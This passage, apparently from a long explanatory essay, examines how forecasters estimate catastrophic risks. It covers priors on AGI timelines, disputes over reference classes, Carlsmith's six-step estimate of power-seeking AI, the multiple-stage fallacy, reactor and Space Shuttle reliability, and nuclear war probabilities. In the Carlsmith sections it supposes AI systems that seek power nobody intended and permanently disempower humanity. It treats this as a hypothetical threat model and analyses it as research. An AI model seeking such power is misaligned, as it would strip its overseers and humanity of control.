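| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 7.0% |

Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, the accompanying *Report on semi-informative priors* gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. These priors are "semi-informative" because they use general knowledge about research but leave out the details of AI.

A low first-trial probability also makes the choice of start date matter much less. Under Laplace's rule, a forecaster who thinks serious work began in 2000 should give a 43% chance of AGI by 2036, against 20% for one who starts counting in 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimates fall to 4.8% and 4.2%.

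The effect of how a trial is defined is harder to remove. A year of AI research today involves far more work than a year in the 1960s. If the total amount of work done so far doubles every ten years, about twice as much work will be done in the 16 years after 2020 as in all the years before. If a trial is a fixed quantity of work, and the work done by 2020 counts as 64 trials, the work of the next 16 years counts as 130. With the same first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with yearly trials to 26%.

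That calculation assumes that every unit of work has the same chance of succeeding. A forecaster who thinks progress gets harder might define a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total work. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, which gives the same result as counting calendar years, and only faster growth than before raises the estimate. *Report on semi-informative priors* similarly finds that faster growth in the number of researchers and in computing power makes an early arrival more likely. All three definitions use the same historical record but make different assumptions about what causes success, so choosing what to count already brings in part of the inside view.

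A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch's summary, rejected the approach entirely. He did not think a "first trial" was clearly defined, let alone that it had a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. This goes too far, since the formula at least shows which assumptions a forecast of 1% or 50% requires. But no dataset contains the first-trial probability of AGI, so Davidson had to choose earlier technologies for comparison, and the reference class problem applies to that choice too.

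The model also gives every failure the same weight. If researchers go six more years without AGI, a forecaster using 1/300 lowers the chance for the period up to 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, however close they have come. Most forecasters have instead come to expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Davidson's figures are best read as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI systems can do.

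Davidson's trials also cover only the first step in a forecast of catastrophe. Both groups in the 2023 study gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which the trials don't cover.

### Choosing the class that suits the conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with its own favourite. He complained that Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was classing advanced AI with programs such as Google Maps, which give advice but leave the user to act. He argued that advanced AI would differ from Google Maps far more than Google Maps differs from other such programs, and that much existing software gives no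 advice at all. He objects most to people who use a reference class to end the discussion by saying that things always turn out a certain way and that looking at the details would be bad reasoning.

His critics replied that he, too, was putting AI in a reference class. By saying that AI is best understood by working through the details, he placed it among subjects for which similar cases are a poor guide. One critic added that his warnings relied on comparing AI to conscious beings, which have wills of their own.

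Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, distinguishes reference classes from analogies. A reference class should contain many cases that very closely resemble the one at hand, a standard he credits to Yudkowsky, while an analogy can rest on a few cases that resemble it more loosely. He quotes someone who claimed that any attempt to understand an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in AI's abilities) must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. By his standard, the comparisons with a more intelligent species and with Y2K are both analogies. He doesn't object to analogies as long as people call them that.

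Defenders of base rates have a good reply to the charge that the choice of comparison class is arbitrary. Forecasters in ordinary tournaments face the same choice, because a question about a coup fits many classes, such as coups in that country, coups in poor countries and coups during recessions. They choose by judgment, with no agreed rule. The Good Judgment Project found that forecasters who use comparison classes still do well, which would be surprising if this freedom of choice made base rates worthless. Kokotajlo has said he agrees with this.

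The reply shows that choosing a class is not hopeless in general, but it carries over poorly to AI for two reasons. First, tournament forecasters learn from their results within months and can notice that they keep picking bad classes, whereas nobody has yet received a score for a forecast of human extinction. Second, the possible classes in a tournament tend to give similar answers. A forecaster torn between 20% and 40% can say 30% and not be badly wrong. One torn between 0.04% and 50% gets 25% by averaging the probabilities and 2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, so the choice of averaging method changes the answer by a factor of more than ten.

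A concerned participant in the 2023 study remarked that disagreement among reference classes should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the fate of less intelligent species is the right comparison, and thinks that comparison implies a 50% risk. Her prior should then be at least 5%, whatever the other classes suggest. A skeptic can reject this conclusion by giving the comparison a weight of one in a thousand, or by saying that it implies a much lower risk before 2100. Both positions are reasonable, but he needs an argument for them other than humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

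Base rates can also help check a claim about AI when similar claims have been made before. Some people argued that AI systems had reached roughly the intelligence of insects just as computers reached the computing power of insects' brains, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had announced insect-level intelligence in a 1988 book, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had reached it in the 1970s. These earlier claims are a good reason to distrust the comparison with insects, but they are not evidence that advanced AI was far away, and progress since then has been fast.

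### Whether AI has any reference class

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how closely past cases resemble them. Coin tosses are at the most similar end, and car accidents are similar enough to past ones for insurers to price the risk. Geopolitical events resemble their past cases much less, and extinction from AI less still. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual reference classes for AI extinction, including animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, and conclude that none is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In their view, a forecaster who picks one of these classes is expressing an intuition, and putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is.

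Tetlock has defended using reference classes for events that look unique. He points out that no country had left the euro before 2015, but a Greek exit still belonged to the class of withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even such events are far less unique than extinction from AI. They seem to be right. Countries had left other agreements for reasons that also applied to Greece. The extinction of mammals in the Americas is a weaker precedent for extinction from AI, because those mammals had not designed the humans who hunted them.

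Reference classes that fit AI poorly can still inform a forecast. The animal cases show that a large advantage in intelligence can be fatal to others without any intent to exterminate them, and the record of failed predictions shows that plausible stories about technology often go wrong. These are reasons to adjust a forecast, although they do not determine its value. Rejecting every class gives no more support to a forecast of 0.1% than to one of 20%, so a forecaster who does so has to use other methods, which in practice means causal models.

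The disagreement over policy may be narrower than it looks. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios instead of treating them as precise estimates. They note that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probability. A government could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about numbers and still prepare in this way. It would find it harder to decide how much to spend, because that depends on how likely it thinks the danger is compared with others.

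### Whether the old pattern still holds

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries, so disputes about AI and jobs have plenty of past cases to draw on, but people still disagree about whether those cases apply. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied the question in *Why They Disagree*, using a set of language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that do not depend on any other.

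On jobs, forecasts made up 19% of the premises but 48% of the root disagreements, while current facts made up 34% of the premises and 7.5% of the root disagreements. Optimists argued that automating routine tasks moves people into more demanding work, and that new jobs have made up for lost ones in the past. Some pessimists answered that AI automates thinking itself, so new jobs will not make up for lost ones this time. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* described this as a dispute over whether past theories apply.

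The same disagreement appeared in arguments about extinction. In separate interviews, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who considers the danger overstated, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled permanently, argued in effect that extinction allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues list whether LeCun's historical pattern extends to irreversible failures as one of the pair's root disagreements.

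The percentages depend on language models' judgment. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking whether the models had reported the arguments faithfully, not whether the models had sorted the disagreements correctly. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of experts. Still, the finding fits the case of jobs well, because the two sides mostly accept the same history. To decide whether it will repeat, they would need to know why new jobs appeared after earlier machines and whether AI removes that cause, which they could not learn from a longer list of past machines.

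## How probabilities are built from causal pathways

Forecasters who work from causes usually list the steps that lead to the event, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances together. If the event could happen in several separate ways, they do this for each and add the results.

Consider again the homeowner by the river, where comparable houses flood in 3% of years. She might put the chance of heavy rain on wet ground next year at 20%, the chance that such rain would push the river over the levee at 30%, and the chance that the water would then reach her door at 50%. The product is 3%. If she also sees a 1% chance that the levee will give way in a year without heavy rain and flood her house, her total is 4%. She can add the two because they cannot happen in the same year; otherwise she would have to subtract the chance of both happening.

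The 30% and the 50% are conditional probabilities. For three steps, the rule is P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*|*A*) × P(*C*|*A* and *B*), where P(*B*|*A*) means the chance of *B* if *A* has happened. The rule is exact, so any error comes from the numbers or from a pathway the forecaster missed. Engineers use this method for complex machines, and some analysts use it to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war.

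### Carlsmith's estimate for AI

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans, carry them out, and understand how power over people would help. He asks how likely it is that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction or collapse and includes anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

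Each percentage in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The "higher figures" are illustrative, and the last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Higher figures | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 90% |
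| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 60% | 58% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 80% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5% | | 20% | 0.2% |

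Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides of most steps. On the third, he notes that developers select systems by how well they perform on some measure and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to hold back a system they can't trust. On the fourth, he expects failures in weaker systems to give some warning, but doubts that warnings will be enough, since governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the disempowerment of everyone, and that people have held back from some technologies, such as human cloning. So he also uses past cases, but to estimate single steps instead of the whole risk.

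Moderate changes to the probabilities of the steps change the total a lot. Raising the first five by 10 to 20 percentage points each, as in the table, gives 20%. Lowering them by the same amounts gives 0.7%. A reader could find either set of numbers reasonable, yet the totals differ by a factor of about 30. Carlsmith's sensitivity tests ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

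Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's October 2023 post, gives the results. The superforecasters thought the first three steps together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but the last three together about fifty times less likely (0.5% against 25%). Breaking the forecast into steps therefore helps locate the disagreement, which is mostly about how much damage a dangerous system would do once in use and how far that damage would spread. Carlsmith regarded the last step as partly a question of ethics, on which he was less inclined to defer to forecasters. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, their overall probability would have been 0.5% instead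 of 0.2%.

When the forecasters estimated the whole risk directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their estimates for the steps. One possible reason is that people do not make their separate estimates consistent with their overall view. Another is that each step's figure is a group median, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

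Carlsmith did not move his estimate far toward the superforecasters', because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and their record on long-range questions was less proven. He did become somewhat more skeptical of his own inside view, reasoning that if higher estimates from them would have made him more confident, their lower ones should make him less confident.

### Many things going wrong, or many things going right

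A forecaster can break either catastrophe or survival into a chain of required steps. In the 2023 debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and some of the concerned group answered that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If each side listed six steps and gave each a 50% chance, the skeptics' list would imply a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and the concerned group's list would imply 98.4%.

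Either calculation can be correct, depending on how the causes fit together. A car with two separate braking systems loses its brakes only if both fail, but a climber whose rope has two knots in it falls if either knot slips. For AI, one thing going right might be enough to prevent disaster, for example if a frightening accident led governments to stop all dangerous development. But if dozens of companies can build such systems, and one uncontrolled system is enough for disaster, every company has to keep its systems under control. The even chances on the two lists don't show which description is closer to the truth.

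The two framings conflict less than they seem to. A complete pathway to an outcome gives a minimum probability for that outcome, since other pathways may also lead there. If the skeptics' six steps would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the product of the steps' probabilities is the minimum risk. If the concerned group's six steps would be enough for survival, the product is the minimum chance of survival, so the risk is at most one minus that product. A risk of 10% would be compatible with both lists. The lists contradict each other only if someone also claims that every step is necessary, which has to be argued separately.

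Carlsmith calls estimates based on his six steps lower bounds because, for example, someone might build the AI systems he worries about out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also restated his argument as a list of ways in which things could turn out well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This had to match his original estimate, because he had reversed the same numbers. He thought the exercise did little to remove the effects of framing, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

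### Why multiplying can understate a risk

The easiest mistake with this method is to estimate a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Without the homeowner's second pathway, the chance in an ordinary year is 20% for heavy rain on wet ground, 6% for a river above the levee, and 3% for water at her door. If she multiplies these, she gets 0.036%, which is about 80 times too low because the three events come together and she has counted the rarity of the rain three times.

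Yudkowsky calls errors of this kind the multiple-stage fallacy. The example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the 2016 race for the Republican presidential nomination. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the later contests as they looked at the outset. Silver should have assumed that Trump had already won the early ones, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than people had thought.

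Trump won the nomination, but one surprising result cannot show that 1.6% was a bad forecast. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. The 25% is better evidence of a mistake, because by then people watching the race could see that the stages were connected.

People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will assign at most 11% to an argument with ten steps, however good the evidence for each. Splitting an argument into more steps can then lower the estimate without any new information. Carlsmith acknowledges this bias, but replies that a short argument can hide steps that have to happen. To check his result, he condensed his six steps to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he already knew his first estimate.

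A forecaster may also leave out a pathway. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model ignored lithium-7's contribution, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They could have checked every step in their calculation without finding the omission.

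### Why a detailed story can overstate it

Detail can also raise estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Spelling out what a hypothesis includes, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it.

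To check that people weren't taking the extra detail as a hint from the researchers, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, although nobody could take a random digit as a hint. Kokotajlo's forecasts of extinction from various causes fit the same pattern, since they would also have added up to more than 100%.

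Someone who reads a long report about how AI might seize power has unpacked the catastrophe but has only a vague idea that things might turn out fine. Someone who lists the ways engineers, companies and governments could notice and stop a dangerous system has unpacked the opposite outcome. Both may end up too confident, but the bias doesn't reliably run in one direction. Tversky and Koehler's theory implies that the judged chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the sum was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A forecaster therefore can't correct for detail by applying a standard discount.

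Adding up many pathways can inflate a risk estimate, much as multiplying many steps can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, describes the error. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 0.5%, so that the total risk is about 5%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going below 3% for any route, and so assigns 3% to each, will arrive at 26%. The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes forecasters underestimate the risk of disasters that require many steps.

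Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own story. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. And most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but admitted he could do so only hazily.

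### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe that the report got wrong is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, the report was probably wrong. One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from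 a statistical model, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York estimated a chance below two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived.

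Independent arguments reduce this problem. The case that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless has three parts, and the second and third each still support the conclusion if the part before fails. The black holes should evaporate almost immediately. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

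Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong makes a large difference only to extreme estimates. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, his 5% becomes 4.2%. But the lowest final forecast among the skeptics in the 2023 study was 0.0001%. A 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, with a 1% risk in that case, would raise it about a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The same correction lowers forecasts close to 100%.

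To use the formula, the forecaster also has to estimate P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest part to estimate. The forecaster can't get it from the failed argument and has to use a prior or a different argument.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear power offers a fair test of the method because reactors have run long enough to produce accidents. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced the sequences of equipment failures and human mistakes that could melt a reactor's core. It multiplied the probabilities along each sequence, added the results, and estimated about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate would imply about one meltdown. Five reactor cores have melted in three major accidents, one at Three Mile Island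 in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

Counting past accidents therefore gives a risk three times the study's figure, and counting melted reactors gives one five times as high. This is some evidence against the study, but not strong evidence, because if one accident was expected, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. The comparison is also rough, since the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima does show the danger of treating failures as independent, because a single tsunami disabled backup generators at several reactors.

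The gap was much wider for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

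A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the Shuttle. That is a failure rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he considered 1 in 1,000 unattainable. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They said that for crewed flights the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman noted that they also cited their past successes when these supported their case.

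He made a similar count for the Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, so he guessed there would be one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance of such a failure per engine per flight, not counting known but unfixed faults. The manufacturer's engineers had estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and its managers 1 in 100,000.

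Managers had also treated earlier flights as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several missions, and officials judged the erosion tolerable because the shuttles had come back. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th mission. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle, all 24 earlier flights would have returned safely 79% of the time, so their record was very weak evidence for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

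NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, it would have been 39%. Feynman gathered the estimates after the Challenger disaster, so hindsight may have raised some of the engineers' figures, but the later flights also support them. NASA flew 110 more missions after redesigning the boosters, and one ended in disaster.

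The Shuttle is a poorer test of multiplying steps than the reactors are, because its managers had not derived their number from a chain of probabilities. They erred by setting aside a relevant record of failures and relying on their confidence in the design. In both cases the count of past failures gave the higher risk, but for AI the longest records, such as humanity's 200,000 years of survival, give the lower one, so neither method is inherently more alarming. Rockets and reactors had failed before, so a count could show what the analysts had underestimated. The Shuttle's working engineers also reached roughly the right answer from their knowledge of how the machine could fail.

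## Nuclear war after eight decades without use

Forecasters have more evidence about nuclear war than about an AI catastrophe. They can count the years since 1945 and study the crises and false alarms that might have started a war. But they disagree about what to count, and about whether the crises are evidence of danger or evidence that safeguards work. Recent estimates of the chance of nuclear war range from about 0.05% to about 1% a year, although forecasters don't all define nuclear war in the same way.

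### Zero, one or two past events

Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than the tournament's definition required. Others replied that the right reference class was hostile uses of nuclear weapons, of which there had been one or two in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count as one event. Some forecasters then treated the Second World War as an outlier and counted only uses outside a world war, which brought the count back to zero. One team noted that the choice of reference class could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

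Neither count fits the question well. A count of zero leaves out smaller attacks that could grow into a catastrophe. A count of one or two relies on attacks on a country that could not strike back, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon against a state that had them. Forecasters also disagreed about whether to treat the risk as constant over time. Some thought the war in Ukraine and US-China tensions made the early 2020s unusually dangerous, and others called this recency bias.

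The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts after they had seen and discussed each other's forecasts:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Implied chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction | 1.9% | 6.9% | 4 |

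The last row is approximate because it divides one median by another. It suggests that the groups disagreed more about what a nuclear war would do than about whether one would happen. Their forecasts were even closer for a smaller event, a single nuclear attack that kills more than 1,000 people by 2030. Superforecasters gave it 4% and experts 4.5%, though only four experts answered.

The institute's explanation is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has been able to test it. Modellers use the soot from volcanic eruptions as a guide, and their results depend on the number, type, location and season of the explosions they assume. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few distrusted the research because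 many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, although one team pointed out that frightening results could have led them to campaign. Forecasters who considered extinction very unlikely noted that a war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in the Arctic or on remote islands.

A base rate can't settle this part of the dispute, because both sides were judging a physical model and there has never been a large nuclear war to check it against.

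### The 2024 survey

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, chose a lower threshold. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

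The experts' median forecast was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so about a quarter of the experts put the risk no higher than the typical superforecaster did. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%. If the risk is the same every year, 5% works out at about 0.25% a year and 1% at about 0.05%.

Participants with low estimates pointed to the record of non-use since 1945, the deterrent effect of retaliation and the rationality of most leaders. Those with high estimates cited current conflicts, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. The shares who called deterrence fragile or robust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so general attitudes to deterrence don't explain the gap in their estimates.

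The participants also forecast three kinds of nuclear detonation outside of tests, using definitions by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. In an accidental detonation, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without orders from leaders. In an inadvertent one, leaders attack because they wrongly believe they are under attack. In a deliberate one, leaders attack with accurate information.

| Detonation before 2030 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | How much it would multiply the risk of catastrophe |
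|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 (experts), 6.7 (superforecasters) |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 (both) |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | 1 (both) |

The groups differed by a factor of two on deliberate use, and by 13 on inadvertent use and 20 on accidents, the two categories for which past close calls are the main evidence. But these differences explain only part of the gap in the overall forecasts. The experts' medians imply about a 0.2% chance that an inadvertent detonation occurs before 2030 and a catastrophe follows by 2045, a small share of their overall forecast of 5%.

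The sample included few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks. People concerned about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it, so the experts' higher median could partly reflect who enters the field.

### Models of how a war could start

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public key cryptography, estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as engineers do. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6% a year, that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. One of the three did, which gives 2% a year for such a crisis. He judged that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The product is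 0.02% to 0.5% a year, the range listed for him in *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a wiki page comparing such estimates. He left out other routes to war, so his total is a minimum.

The first two numbers come from counting, although Hellman had to decide which events to count. The last two are judgments, and they account for the entire 25-fold difference between the ends of his range.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled only inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia after a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine to cause an accident. A warning system has to report an attack that isn't happening, the people who check the warning have to fail to dismiss it, and leaders have to launch before they learn the truth. The probabilities depend partly on whether the two countries are already in a crisis, when an attack would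 seem more plausible. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* gives their range as 0.0001% to 7% a year. Eight decades without nuclear use rule out a constant 7% but provide almost no evidence about the bottom of the range.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. They described 14 scenarios, which differ in whether a conventional war or a crisis comes first, whether leaders escalate on purpose, and whether a false alarm or a terrorist explosion is involved. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not calculate a total probability. The model makes it harder to overlook a route, but a forecaster who uses it still has to estimate how close each incident came to nuclear war.

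### What a close call shows

Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament listed past close calls and gave each one a chance of ending in war. A group on the forecasting site Metaculus reasoned similarly. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, 13 of the site's most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia before the end of the year. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) defined that as at least 100 warheads launched by each side. The forecasters considered a mistake or false alarm the most likely cause. They counted two such incidents in 50 years, a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket launch that alarmed Russia in 1995, which gives a base rate of 4% a year. For false alarms to account for the whole 0.35%, each would need roughly a one in ten chance of ending in full-scale war, and estimating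 that chance requires a judgment about what leaders would do.

A longer list of close calls doesn't help a forecaster much without some knowledge of how near the incidents came to war. Suppose a forecaster applies the uniform prior to the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected. Since none led to war, the chance that the next one will is 1/62, or 1.6%. There were 0.82 incidents a year over the 73 years to 2018, so the yearly risk is 1.3%. Ignoring the incidents and counting 73 years without nuclear war gives 1/75, which is also 1.3%. Each addition to the list makes close calls seem more frequent but less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel.

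Hellman makes this point in a later chapter by comparing each year of deterrence to a coin toss, with heads meaning nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row are weak evidence about the chance of heads, but it matters whether the coin sometimes teetered before it fell. People disagree about which events count as such near misses. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, and others talked him out of it. One reader will conclude that the world survived because of who happened to be on that submarine, while another will see a safeguard in the fact that military crews include people who can restrain a captain.

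The 1995 incident is just as ambiguous. The Norwegian rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open, but the system gave him time, and he waited until it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. But relations with the West were friendly then, and a commenter in a 2022 online debate asked whether Vladimir Putin would have waited as long after months of hostility. If a crisis makes leaders more likely to believe a false alarm, several safeguards can weaken at the same time.

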